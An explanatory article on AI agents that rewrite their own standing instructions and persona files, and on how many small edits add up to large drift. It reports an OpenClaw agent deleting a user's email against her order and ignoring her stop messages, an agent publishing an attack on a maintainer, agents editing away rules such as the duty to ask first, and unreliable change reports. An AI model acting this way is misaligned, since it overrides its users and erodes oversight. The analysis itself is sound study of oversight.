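# AI agents that rewrite their own system prompts and standing instructions

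## What are standing instructions, and how does an agent rewrite them?

An AI agent is a program that gives text to a language model and turns part of the model's output into actions, such as sending a message or changing a file. Most agents work under standing instructions, which a person writes beforehand to set out the agent's job, manner and limits. Some agents can change these instructions. Such an agent may add a rule after a mistake or rewrite the description of its own character, and the new wording then shapes every later conversation.

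An agent asked about any one of these changes can give a reason for it, the *local rationale*, which may well be sensible. A user who has let an agent run for months also needs to know the *cumulative drift*, which is how far the current instructions and the behavior they produce have moved from the *baseline version*, the last one that a person knowingly approved. Anyone who relies on the agent's word instead of reading the files needs it to report this drift accurately, not just justify each change.

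### What the model receives

A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next. What it learned in training is stored in its *weights*, a very large set of numbers that conversation doesn't change. Everything else has to be supplied as text in the *context window*, the limited input that the model can process at once. When a session ends, that text is gone unless the surrounding program saved it. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page about agents run by a Northeastern University group, sums up the practical result as "If it's not in a file, it didn't happen."

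OpenClaw, the program those agents run on, is a convenient example because its files are plain text that anyone can open. It is open-source software that people install on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Each agent has a folder. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), the folder's AGENTS.md file holds the operating instructions (behavioural rules, priorities and conventions for keeping memory), and SOUL.md holds the persona, tone and behavioural boundaries. Smaller files hold the agent's name and a checklist for when a timer starts it. OpenClaw builds a new *system prompt*, the governing text that precedes the conversation, for every run and includes these files in it, according to the project's documentation page *System prompt*. An earlier version of that page says the files enter the context window "on every turn", with a few exceptions,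 so the model does not have to look them up.

*Standing instructions* are text that the program loads into the model's input at every session to tell the model how to behave. An edit to a standing-instruction file therefore applies to all later sessions, and nobody has to repeat the instruction. SOUL.md is a *persona file*, which is a standing-instruction file about character, values and manner. By default, OpenClaw cuts any single file at 20,000 characters and the whole set at 60,000, with a marker at the cut. A rule in the part that is cut stays in the file on disk but has no effect.

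*Memory notes* are stored facts and past events that an agent can load later. The sample prompt in Nous Research's *Prompt Assembly*, part of the documentation for an agent program named Hermes, contains both a memory note ("Default editor is nvim") and an instruction ("Always run `make lint` before committing"). The distinction isn't sharp, because a note that the user prefers concise answers will tend to shorten the answers much as a rule would. The files don't fully separate the two either. OpenClaw keeps its daily notes out of the prompt on ordinary turns until the model searches for them, but both OpenClaw and Hermes have a curated memory file, MEMORY.md, which normally loads alongside the instructions. A line in that file that is worded as a command and loads every time is effectively a standing instruction.

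None of this touches the weights. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, put the distinction formally. They use *harness* for everything around the model that governs its running, including prompts, memory, tools and control code. The model *M* stays fixed. If *H*ₖ₋₁ is the harness before round *k*, and *B*ₖ is the batch of runs it produces together with their outcomes, then

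*H*ₖ = Update(*H*ₖ₋₁, *B*ₖ),

and when no revision gets through, *H*ₖ simply equals *H*ₖ₋₁. Two conditions have to hold before they count this as self-evolution. Feedback from the system's own runs must shape the revisions, with the means of making further revisions still in place afterwards, and a later run must load what the earlier one stored. Adding entries to a log under a fixed rule fails the test. A *self-edit* is a narrower thing: a change to standing instructions that the agent itself writes and that takes effect in later sessions.

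Wei and colleagues also see an advantage in keeping adaptation in text. People can read instructions and compare versions, whereas tracing a difference in behaviour to a difference between two sets of weights can take controlled experiments. This is true, although people can compare versions only if someone has kept the old one.

### An early form: MemGPT

In *MemGPT*, Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023) had already built a model that edits part of its own prompt. Context windows were short at the time, and their goal was for the model to manage its limited input the way an operating system manages scarce memory, by moving material between the context window and outside storage.

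Packer and colleagues split the model's input into three parts. The first is a set of read-only system instructions that explain how the memory works. The second is the *working context*, a fixed-size block and the only part the model can edit. It can do so only through function calls, which are structured requests in its output that the program checks and carries out. If a call fails, the error message goes back to the model. The third part is a rolling queue of recent messages. Packer and colleagues meant the working context to hold key facts about the user and about "the persona the agent is adopting". The model could therefore revise both its notes about the user and the description of the agent's own character without human intervention.

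*AUGUSTUS* (2025) describes an agent that handles several media and can edit its own persona. The user chooses the initial persona, which is stored in a sub-block of the system instructions for "guiding how you behave and respond". The model has one function for adding text to this block and another for replacing text, which removes the old wording from the block.

### One self-edit from start to finish

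Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026) describes a small case from February 2026 that shows the whole cycle. A researcher at the company ran OpenClaw on a small computer in the office.

The trigger was a remark by the researcher, who pointed out that the agent was going round in circles while debugging a script and suggested that it take notes on what it had already tried. A trigger doesn't have to come from a person. In its template for operating rules, OpenClaw tells the agent to update AGENTS.md or the relevant *skill* (a file of instructions for one kind of task) whenever it learns a lesson, and to review its recent daily notes every few days. The reason, given in an earlier version of the template, is that "mental notes" are lost when a session restarts, while files remain.

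The next step is reflection, in which the model describes what went wrong and what a later session would need to know. The local rationale for the edit comes from this step. The model produces the rationale and the edit in the same stretch of generation, which is one reason not to treat the rationale as an independent check on the edit.

Then the model drafts the text. The researcher's suggestion was about one script, but the agent wrote, "I should be structured and take notes while debugging to avoid running in circles." This line mentions neither the script nor the researcher, and it applies to all debugging from then on. Nobody asked for the wider scope, though it is hard to object to in this case.

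Writing a standing instruction is technically simple. The model outputs a request to change a file, and the program carries it out. If the edit replaces existing text, the old wording survives only if a backup or a version-control system (software that stores past versions of a file) has kept it.

At the next session the program reloads the file, and the model receives the line without the conversation that produced it. The line alone doesn't show whether a user dictated the rule or the agent inferred it in an earlier session from something the user did. OpenClaw partly addresses this for recorded user preferences by instructing the agent to put the date of observation and a status above each directive, and to mark an old directive as superseded when the preference changes. Without such upkeep, outdated lines stay in effect. Slides from UT Austin on instruction files in code repositories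 give the example of a note that requires a workaround for a fault in the code. If a programmer later removes the workaround but forgets the note, every future session starts with an instruction to use it.

Finally, the new instruction affects the agent's behavior. The researcher reports that the agent did take notes from then on, "for the most part". Lapses are to be expected, because instructions in a prompt influence a model's output but cannot compel it. OpenClaw describes the safety guardrails in its own system prompt as "advisory, not enforcement" and recommends permissions, approvals and sandboxing for anyone who wants hard limits.

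A second exchange in the same account concerns how an agent reports changes to its instructions. OpenClaw, the researcher writes, updates all seven of its prompt files on its own. The file about the user contained a "strategic decision filter" that the user had never dictated but that seemed accurate. The soul file was mostly the stock text, with a short section on things learned. When asked why the soul file had not changed more, the agent answered that it had not had "enough experience to rewrite the foundational stuff yet". This answer is a small *change report*, an agent's own account of how its instructions have changed over time. Because the file was open, the user could check that the foundational text had not been rewritten, but nothing in the file could confirm the agent's explanation.

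### Who may edit, and who finds out

Designers have made quite different choices about all this, and four designs cover most of the range.

OpenClaw gives the agent the most freedom. A new agent's starter text, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, ends with "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it." Shortly before that, it instructs the agent: "If you change this file, tell the user". This instruction is useful but limited. It does not specify what to tell the user, so a message that the soul file has changed would satisfy it. It applies to each edit and does not require an occasional summary of all the changes. By its wording, it also covers only "this file" and not AGENTS.md, which *Agents of Chaos* identifies as the primary file governing how the agent behaves. And because the instruction is in a file the agent may rewrite, the agent can remove the duty by deleting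 the sentence.

OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* advises users not to turn the file into a changelog. This makes sense, since every line takes up room in the prompt and old wordings would muddy the current one. The guide also recommends keeping the instructions "concise and versioned" if the user wants a stable personality. The user therefore has to keep the history outside the file, in version control or in copies.

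The guide also supplies a request that users can paste in to have the agent rewrite SOUL.md. One of its eight items is "Delete every rule that sounds corporate", and the test is whether the rule could appear in an employee handbook. The user orders the rewrite, but the agent decides which rules to delete. The stock template tells the agent to check before taking public actions that nobody asked for, a rule that could easily appear in an employee handbook. Whether a given model would delete it is uncertain, but a user who liked the livelier tone might not notice if it did.

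The tool that agents use to change OpenClaw's configuration refuses to rewrite certain settings on command execution, but OpenClaw deliberately lets agents rewrite SOUL.md. Researchers who need a stable persona have had to restrict this, and they have done so in two ways. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) adapted the soul file and added a last line, "Don't modify this file. Read only.", which works if the model complies. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) withheld permission to write to the file, which does not depend on the model's cooperation. This was to try to prevent the kind of personality drift that Scott Shambaugh had documented in an agent named MJ Rathbun.

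Hermes divides the files between the user and the agent. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* lists SOUL.md as the user's file. The program creates a starter version if none exists and never overwrites an existing one. The agent uses a dedicated memory tool to maintain MEMORY.md, its notes on the work, and USER.md, its notes on the user. The user can list and edit the entries, and can turn on a setting that holds each save for approval. Nous Research's *Use SOUL.md with Hermes* lists "stable" first among the qualities of a strong soul file, an outlook that clearly differs from OpenClaw's.

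Hermes puts a frozen snapshot of its memory files into the prompt when a session starts. If a file changes mid-session, Hermes saves the change to disk immediately but doesn't add it to the prompt until the next session, or until the program rebuilds the prompt for some other reason. Until then, anyone reading the files to follow changes will see different text from what the agent is using. Hermes also scans the files it loads for signs of malicious instructions. It blocks a project file that fails the scan, but it loads a soul file that fails, with a warning, on the ground that the file is "human-approved on write", which is sound reasoning only as long as nobody but people writes to the file.

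Nous Research checks changes to its own prompt text much more closely than either program checks changes to the user's. When a developer proposes a change that alters the stock prompt, an automatic job posts the difference so that reviewers can catch wording changes they might otherwise miss, and a core group must approve the change before it is merged. Nous Research notes that this comparison never includes the user's SOUL.md or other local files.

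The third design, moo-agent, keeps the agent's additions in a separate file from the original instructions. It is a small program that plays a character on a DjangoMOO server, a text-based virtual world. DjangoMOO's *Running an Autonomous Agent* describes the two files. A person writes SOUL.md, and the program never changes it while running. The agent can only add to the second file, SOUL.patch.md, by including one of three commands in its output. The first command adds a reflex, which pairs a text pattern with an action that the program performs whenever the pattern appears, without calling the model. The second adds a shorthand for a game command. The third adds a free-text note under "Lessons Learned", which becomes part of the system prompt in every later session.

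Acceptance seems to be a formality, although the documentation uses the terms "proposals" and "accepted patches". In DjangoMOO's *Inside the Agent*, the program applies the commands in the order they appear in the model's reply, and the one filter in the code reference, DjangoMOO's *moo.agent.soul*, skips entries that are already there. Each patch appears in yellow on the operator's screen, time-stamped logs of every session accumulate on the disk, and deleting the patch file restores the original character. If an original reflex and a learned one match the same text, the original takes precedence. The free-text notes have no such rule, and a note can conflict with the mission statement above it without changing its wording.

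When an agent restarts, moo-agent gives it the last 40 relevant entries from the previous log, leaving out what DjangoMOO calls "system/patch noise". The agent gets back its thoughts, actions and goals, as well as the content of its patches, which is merged into the prompt. The log entries that record when it made those patches stay on the disk for the operator.

With GEPA the editing moves out of the agent's working life into a separate optimisation run. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, start from a system with one or more prompts, a set of training tasks, a measure that scores each result between 0 and 1, and a budget of runs. They want the prompts that give the highest expected score within the budget, and the weights stay fixed throughout. The program divides the tasks into one set for feedback and another for selection, and then repeats a cycle:

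1. It picks a candidate version of the system from a pool, runs it on a small batch of feedback tasks, and collects the scores along with a full trace of each run and any written feedback, such as error messages from a compiler.
2. A model receives the current prompt with all this material, attributes the successes and failures to particular parts of the prompt, and writes a new version.
3. The program runs the new version on the same batch. If the average score has risen, the version joins the pool with a record of its parent, and the program scores it on the whole selection set. If not, the version goes no further.

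Step 3 is an *acceptance gate*, a test that a proposed edit must pass to be kept. In step 1, the program finds the top scorers on each selection task, discards any that another version dominates, and draws from the rest at random, favouring versions that lead on more tasks. It chooses this way because always refining the version with the best average can lead to a dead end. A prompt that solves one unusual problem can therefore remain a candidate. When the budget runs out, the program selects the version with the best average over the selection set.

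The edits can be drastic. Agrawal and colleagues show a prompt that began as one sentence, telling the model to produce a search query from a question and a summary, and grew into a page of guidance with sections on purpose, lessons and strategy. The lessons include a worked example about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011, presumably left over from a training task. GEPA is only loosely "self-editing", since a person starts the run and the system does not rewrite itself in the middle of a job. But it leaves the most complete record of the four. Anyone who keeps the pool can trace the winning prompt back through its ancestors to the seed and see how each one scored. However, the gate tests only the score, so an edit based on a mistaken diagnosis will pass if it raises the score.

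| Design | Who may edit | What record remains | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's SOUL.md | The agent and the user | The current text; older versions if the user keeps them | The user, if the agent follows the line about telling them |
| Hermes | The user edits SOUL.md; the agent edits MEMORY.md and USER.md | The current memory entries, open to listing and editing | The user in advance, with write approval switched on; otherwise whoever looks |
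| moo-agent | A person edits SOUL.md; the agent adds to SOUL.patch.md | Every added entry, plus session logs | The operator, on screen, as it happens |
| GEPA | An optimiser, through a model that reflects on test runs | Every accepted version, with its parent and scores | Whoever runs the optimiser |

### How a rule enters a file: the deleted inbox

The best-known example of an agent writing itself a rule followed an accident. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had tried OpenClaw successfully on a test inbox for some weeks before she pointed it at her real email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. The agent cleared out messages in bulk anyway, more than 200 by Dataconomy's count. She sent several orders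 to stop from her phone, but it continued until she ran to the computer and killed the processes. ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails* reproduces her post about it, dated 23 February 2026.

The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* attributes the deletions to where Yue had given her instruction, which was in the conversation. Her real inbox was large enough to fill the context window, and when that happens OpenClaw replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, a step known as *compaction*. The summary kept the task but left out her restriction on it.

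Yue then asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait for approval. It apologized and replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is hard to reconcile with the compaction explanation. If the summary had dropped the condition, the model didn't have it in context while deleting email, and saw it again only when Yue's question restated it. Some trace of the original instruction may also have survived. The agent would have given much the same reply in either case, so the reply is poor evidence of what had happened inside the session.

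According to The Daily Star, the agent also told Yue that it had turned the episode into a firm rule in its memory, requiring it to present a plan and get her approval before acting. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent promised to add her request as a permanent rule, and that the edit went into MEMORY.md. Dataconomy describes the new rule as a ban on autonomous bulk operations, which may well be part of the same entry. Both the approval requirement and the ban are broader than Yue's request, which was for the agent to hold off on one inbox until she gave the word. She probably welcomed the extra caution, but the agent set the scope of the rule. Its description of the rule in chat is also no substitute for the line in the file, which is what later sessions will load.

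The choice of file mattered too. MEMORY.md is nominally for memory notes, but this entry functioned as a standing instruction. The duty to tell the user about changes concerns SOUL.md, so it did not apply, and Yue heard about the edit because she was already confronting the agent. Under OpenClaw's current documentation, the agent loads MEMORY.md only in direct chats with its owner. When it hands part of a job to a *sub-agent*, a second session that works on its behalf, that session receives only AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md. A sub-agent assigned to clean up a mailbox would therefore start without the rule unless the main agent passed it on. If the rule had been in AGENTS.md, the template's designated place for lessons, the sub-agent would have received it.

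## What does the MJ Rathbun incident show about a self-edited persona file?

Summer Yue learned of her agent's new rule because she was questioning the agent at the time. The anonymous operator of another OpenClaw agent, MJ Rathbun, paid much less attention. After the agent publicly attacked a stranger, the operator could not say when two of the most combative lines in its persona file had appeared or changed. The researchers who withheld write access to SOUL.md interpreted this as personality drift, but other explanations also fit the known facts, and the records that could confirm drift have never been made public.

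### The attack and the release of the file

In February 2026 the agent, using a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it. The agent researched him, published a post of about 1,100 words on its blog accusing him of gatekeeping, and linked to the post in a comment on the project. In that comment, which Willison (2026) reproduces, it wrote, "Judge the code, not the coder." It later posted an apology but left the attack online.

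Shambaugh described the incident in several posts, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog. The operator came forward anonymously in the middle of the month and released the text of SOUL.md. They called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, and the operator switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent did.

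The operator says they gave the agent very little guidance. They told it to set itself timed reminders for almost everything and to blog often, so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages. Their messages to it were five or ten words long, such as "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me". They deny ordering the attack or reading it before the agent posted it. They say that when the agent passed on the angry reactions, they told it only to "act more professional". They kept it running for six days after the attack and have not explained why.

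### How the file differs from the stock text

OpenClaw's template as of the end of January 2026 is the natural text to compare with the published file, which keeps the template's continuity section word for word. The template may not be the true baseline, because nobody knows which wording the operator last read and approved. The rewrite request in OpenClaw's personality guide is also relevant.

| MJ Rathbun's file | January template | Rewrite request |
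|---|---|---|
| "Your a scientific programming God!" | "You're becoming someone." | Nothing similar |
| Have strong opinions and stop hedging with "it depends" | Have opinions | Nearly the same words as the file |
| Never open with "Great question"; just answer | Skip "Great question!" and just help | Nearly the same words as the file |
| One sentence if one sentence is enough | Concise when needed, thorough when it matters | Nearly the same words as the file |
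| Be funny, call things out, swear "when it lands" | No such rules | Nearly the same words as the file |
| "Don't stand down" | Nothing similar | Nothing similar |
| "Champion Free Speech" | Nothing similar | Nothing similar |
| Don't be an asshole or leak private things; "Everything else is fair game" | Four boundaries, one of them to ask before acting externally when in doubt | Delete every rule that sounds corporate |

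The file also lacks two of the template's core truths. One is that the agent should remember it is a guest in somebody's life. The other is that it should earn trust, and in particular be careful with emails, tweets and "anything public".

Most discussion has focused on the lines somebody added to the file. The Shamblog quotes a commentator who suspects that the "god" line and the free-speech line triggered the agent's behavior, while calling the overall configuration "very tame". The deletions deserve at least as much attention, because the January text would have given the agent a written reason to check with its operator before publishing an attack on a named person. It might have published anyway, since the operator had told it to blog often and to respond without asking. Nobody has reported running the same agent with and without the deleted lines, so their effect is a guess, as is the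 effect of the added ones.

Shambaugh says some of the added lines have "a distinctly human voice", especially the "God" line, which uses "Your" for "You're", and the line on free speech, which misspells "amendment". He thinks many others resemble AI writing, and he counts them as evidence that the agent edited the file itself.

The rewrite request weakens that inference considerably. Nearly all the polished lines on opinions, openings, brevity, humour, candour and swearing closely match it, including the examples of when to swear. If the operator pasted the request in, a model wrote those lines in a single rewrite at a person's request, and they didn't develop through gradual drift. The request would also explain why the boundaries are missing.

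Two small changes of wording fit this story. The request, written in the user's voice, contains "If I'm about to do something dumb, say so," which became "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so" in the file. Likewise, "one sentence is what I get" became "one sentence is what you get!" Everywhere else in the file "you" means the agent, but in these two places it seems to mean the user. A model could easily make that slip when turning a user's demands into its own resolutions, though a careless human editor could too.

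There is no evidence that this operator used the request. The agent could also have found it online and applied it unprompted, which would make the rewrite a self-edit. Indie Hackers' *OpenClaw的班味儿太重?* (2026), a post in Chinese dated 14 February, reproduces the eight items and credits OpenClaw's author with announcing them. It is unclear whether the request was public by 11 February, when the attack was posted. The operator released only one version of the file, about six days after the attack, so the rewrite could also have come after the attack, in which case the new lines played no part in it.

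The operator could not date two of the lines, and neither comes from the template or the request. "Champion Free Speech" is the entry with the misspelling. "Don't stand down" is the only entry with curly apostrophes instead of straight ones in the file as The Shamblog prints it. Shambaugh points out the same difference on the blog, where the agent's posts have straight apostrophes and the operator's statement has curly ones, and he infers that the operator wrote the statement in a word processor and copied it over. By that reasoning, "Don't stand down" came from a different source than the text around it, perhaps a message typed by a person. This is weak evidence, since models can produce curly apostrophes and the agent may have copied the line from a web page.

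### Who was behind the attack

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, meaning that the operator did not order, review or approve the post. He estimates a 20% chance that the operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. These are his own judgments, and he was the target, but he sets out the evidence for each.

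The argument that the agent acted on its own relies largely on timing. The Shamblog used GitHub records to reconstruct a 59-hour block of activity, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, in which the agent acted at regular intervals day and night. It published the attack eight hours into this block, which also includes the code submission and the apology. It produced posts of around a thousand words back to back, with research and obvious factual errors, faster than a person could have written them by hand. It had also been blogging before the dispute and attacked nobody else afterwards, whereas Shambaugh thinks a troll would have attacked more people.

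This evidence makes a human author unlikely, but it does much less to rule out an operator who sent one short message at the right moment, because such a message would leave no trace on GitHub. Shambaugh acknowledges that the operator could have sent messages throughout the 59 hours and that there are no activity logs beyond GitHub. The operator cannot be verified, made a half-hearted apology and may have invented the whole statement, including the soul file. Somebody launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading, which would provide a motive, though Shambaugh suspects opportunists with no connection to the agent.

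His evidence for a human impostor is that no attack of this kind had happened before, and that a Tsinghua University study attributed an estimated 54% of activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to people posing as bots.

One item on his list of evidence for autonomy is the agent's own copy of the soul file, which it published in a post about its configuration. That copy matches the operator's except that the last several lines are missing. But both copies come from the agent's blog, which the operator could upload to and had used to post the statement, so they corroborate each other less than copies from two separate parties would.

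### Written by the operator, or edited by the agent

Within the 75%, Shambaugh describes a range of possibilities. At one end, the operator wrote the file more or less as published, and the attack was a foreseeable result of negligence. At the other, the file drifted as the agent repeatedly edited it, in what he calls a random walk steered by the starting text and the places where the agent spent its time. He gives no separate odds for the two, but his best guess is something in between, in which the operator seeded several lines, the agent made some edits and additions, and the operator supervised the result only loosely.

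His evidence that the operator was the author includes the misspellings, the operator's admission of giving at least some feedback, and the "social experiment", which suggests somebody interested in provoking a reaction. The operator also had an obvious incentive to play down their part. He also cites the instruction to tell the user about changes, presumably because an operator who had received such notices would have known about the edits.

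As evidence of self-editing, he cites the template's invitation to the agent to update the file, the lines that resemble AI writing, and the operator's claim to have steered the agent very little. The operator also said that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on and could have absorbed ideas there. Finally, the operator said they did not know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were "introduced or modified". That would be odd if they had written both lines within the month, unless they were dodging responsibility.

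"Champion Free Speech" therefore counts as evidence on both sides, because it looks typed by a human but the operator cannot say when it was added. Both facts would fit if the operator made the remark in passing in a chat and the agent copied it into the file, misspelling included. The agent would then have made the edit using the operator's words. Style is a poor guide to authorship when two parties can write to a file and either can paste in the other's text.

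The persona file had little calendar time to drift. Feedbagel's *Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun* quotes the operator describing "the last two weeks or so" with the agent, and Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026), a secondary source, dates the GitHub account to 31 January, about eleven days before the attack. But an agent that wakes itself on timers day and night can run many sessions in that time and could edit the file in each one, so the short period rules out little without a count of the edits.

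The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* states that the agent "was told" to have strong opinions and to support freedom of speech, and that the file "drove" its aggression. Both claims go further than the evidence. If the published file is genuine and was in use at the time, the agent did receive those lines as instructions, but it may have written some of them itself.

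Whether the operator or the agent wrote the persona file matters a great deal for understanding what self-editing does to an agent. If the operator wrote every line, the incident would be a case of bad instructions, not self-editing. Shambaugh thinks the exact scenario matters little because personalised harassment has become easy either way, which is fair as a judgement about the threat to people like him.

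### What the duty to report changes can prove

The published file keeps the template's closing instructions to update the file and report any changes. Shambaugh treats the reporting instruction as evidence against the agent having edited the file itself. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the agent would have followed the instruction and whether the operator would have noticed the report.

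An operator's silence about an edit is weak evidence that none was made if the operator rarely reads the agent's reports. Suppose the agent made one edit, with chance *c* that it reported the edit and chance *r* that the operator read the report and mentioned it later. The chance that the operator says nothing about the edit is then 1 − *cr*. If there was no edit, silence is certain, so silence multiplies the odds of an edit by 1 − *cr*. If those odds start even and *c* is 0.9, silence from an attentive operator (*r* = 0.9) lowers the probability of an edit from 50% to about 16%, while silence from an inattentive one (*r* = 0.1) lowers it only to about 48%. These figures are invented, but MJ Rathbun's operator, who had arranged not to get messages, was surely closer to the second case.

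The public record is consistent with three histories. The agent may never have edited the file, so it had nothing to report. It may have edited the file and said so in messages that the operator skimmed or forgot. Or it may have edited the file and told nobody. All three would leave one text containing the instruction and an operator who mentions no notices. The agent would have failed to report only in the third, and no public evidence favours that history over the other two.

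It is not certain that the agent's file still contained the instruction. The agent's copy lacks the last several lines of the operator's copy, which, judging by their position, should include the duty to report and the invitation to edit. The agent may have cut its copy short when posting it, and The Shamblog warns that the post may be incomplete or inaccurate. The lines may also have been missing from the agent's file by then.

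The agent's own statements don't settle any of this. It wrote of the soul file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." That may well be accurate, since the file it loads contains no history, but it is useless as a change report. The agent was more definite but less reliable in a comment that The Shamblog quotes, where it wrote that it had received guidance after the incident to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing". Neither phrase matches the one the operator remembers. The agent also named itself, "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", as the person who had deployed it. Shambaugh found the comment confused and advised against trusting it much.

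Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh publicly asked for the history of the soul file. Dated copies would show whether the text changed after the operator first set it up, and whether "Don't stand down" was there on 11 February. They would not show who made a change, since both the operator and the agent could write to the file. Identifying who did requires the session logs, which record a self-edit as the model's request to write to SOUL.md, along with whatever the model had just read, such as a message from the operator or a thread on Moltbook. The agent's messages would show whether a notice followed each edit and what it contained, and the operator's replies might show whether anyone had read it. Any logs kept by the model providers would be less useful, because the operator habitually switched between companies and each would have only part of the record.

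## How can many small, reasonable edits add up to a large change?

With dated copies of MJ Rathbun's soul file, anyone could have compared each copy with the one before it, or the last copy with the first. The results can be very different, because a file may change so little between versions that no edit looks worth questioning, yet still end up far from the original.

### The arithmetic

Take one measure of behaviour, such as the share of a fixed set of test situations in which the agent acts without asking. Let *b*₀ be its value under the baseline version and *b*ₖ its value after the *k*th edit. If no edit moves the measure by more than *t*, then after *n* edits

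|*b*ₙ − *b*₀| ≤ |*b*₁ − *b*₀| + |*b*₂ − *b*₁| + … + |*b*ₙ − *b*ₙ₋₁| ≤ *n* × *t*.

If each edit can shift the measure by at most *t* = 0.03, then *n* = 20 edits can shift it by at most 0.60. An agent that acted without asking in 20% of the situations could end up doing so in 80%, but only if all twenty edits shifted the measure by the full 0.03 in the same direction. If each edit is equally likely to raise or lower the measure by 0.03, independently of the others, much of the movement cancels out, and the typical (root-mean-square) distance from the baseline is √*n* × *t*, or about 0.13.

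Real edits probably fall somewhere in between, because edits by one agent for one user often share causes. Even a modest lean in one direction adds up. If two edits in three raise the measure and the third lowers it, the average gain is 0.01 per edit, or 0.20 after 20 edits and 0.60 after 60. Sixty edits with no lean would typically move the measure by only 0.23.

Suppose a reviewer compares each version with the previous one and rejects any edit that moves the measure by more than 0.05. Every edit moves it by 0.03, so all twenty pass, whether the total comes to 0.60 or 0.13. A reviewer who instead compared each version with the baseline, with a limit of 0.20, would stop the one-way series at the seventh edit. They would also stop about 23% of the random series within twenty edits, because random movements sometimes add up. In a short note on agents that rewrite their own prompts, Bhayani,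 a software engineer, recommends comparing with the original because comparison with the last state "only hides compounding drift", but he gives no data.

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, apply the same sum to an agent's stored memory. If each round of summarising adds an error of at most ε, the error after *T* rounds is at most *T* × ε. If the program corrects the memory every *N* rounds against a log of raw observations that nothing can alter, errors build up only between corrections, and the bound falls to *N* × ε plus whatever error the correction leaves behind. This result is useful, but it assumes that the correction works, which is the hard part. Lam and colleagues also expect drift to grow roughly linearly without such corrections. They have not tested this, and it doesn't follow from the bound, since errors in random directions grow only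 with the square root of the number of rounds.

Twenty edits would be a lot for an ordinary instruction file in a code repository. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes these files as evolving configuration. *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (Voria, Cannavale and colleagues, 2026) reports over 10,000 recorded changes across 2,303 files, or a little more than four per file. But an agent that reviews its notes every three days and changes one line each time will make twenty edits in two months.

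### One rule in ten versions

The following example is invented. An office assistant agent starts with a rule that its user wrote, and edits it nine times.

| Version | Rule | Local rationale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ask before sending any message to an outsider. | Written by the user |
| 1 | Ask before sending any message to an outsider, except to acknowledge receipt. | The user approved a dozen acknowledgements without changing a word. |
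| 2 | Ask before sending any message to an outsider, except to acknowledge receipt or confirm a meeting. | A client waited a day for confirmation of a time the user had already chosen. |
| 3 | Ask before sending any message to an outsider, except for routine replies. | One general term is clearer than a growing list. |
| 4 | Ask before sending a non-routine message to a new outside contact. | The user said of a long-standing supplier, "You know her, just answer." |
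| 5 | Ask before sending a sensitive message to a new outside contact. | "Non-routine" led to a pointless question about a lunch order. |
| 6 | Ask before sending a sensitive message to a new outside contact, unless the matter is urgent and the user is unreachable. | A hotel booking lapsed while the user was on a flight. |
| 7 | Ask before sending a sensitive message to a new outside contact, unless waiting would cause a delay. | The agent could not reliably tell whether the user was unreachable. |
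| 8 | As version 7, and if the agent sends without asking, tell the user afterwards. | A message took the user by surprise. |
| 9 | Send messages to outsiders promptly. Tell the user afterwards about sensitive ones to new contacts. | Waiting always causes some delay, so the exception already covered every case. |

Suppose a journalist who has never contacted the agent before writes to ask about planned redundancies. Under version 0, the agent asks the user before answering. Under version 9, it answers and the user finds out later. If a long-standing client disputes an invoice under version 9, the user doesn't find out at all, because the agent only has to report exchanges with new contacts.

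None of the rationales is false, and the one for version 9 is correct. Asking always takes time, so version 7 had already removed the duty to ask, and version 9 only made the wording match. A reviewer who compared version 9 with version 8 would find almost no difference in what the agent does. Version 8 even added a safeguard. The damage is easy to see only in a comparison of version 9 with version 0, which shows that the word "ask" has disappeared.

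Most of the change comes from exceptions that become broader. An exception starts with one case in which the rule caused trouble. The next edit extends it to the category that case seems to belong to, which includes other cases that nobody considered. In version 4, for example, a remark about one supplier became a rule about everyone the agent had written to before.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) found something similar in OpenClaw. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, they tested whether ordinary conversation can loosen an agent's standing defaults without an attacker. They ran OpenClaw on four language models through simulated conversations of 24 turns, then examined the changes in its files. One of the four models, GPT-5.4, had generated the conversations.

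In one run described turn by turn, a user is preparing a summary for a team meeting. At turn 2 the user says, "For these small actions, just do them directly". At turn 8 the user asks the agent to write down the defaults it is applying, and the agent records them in MEMORY.md. The user later asks the agent to fill in missing fields in expense records from the user's usual pattern (turn 18), switch methods when a tool fails (turn 20) and carry the behaviour over to similar chat, documentation and workflow tasks (turn 24). By the end, MEMORY.md has 69 new lines, including "Execute first" and a default to handle things directly without needing to ask.

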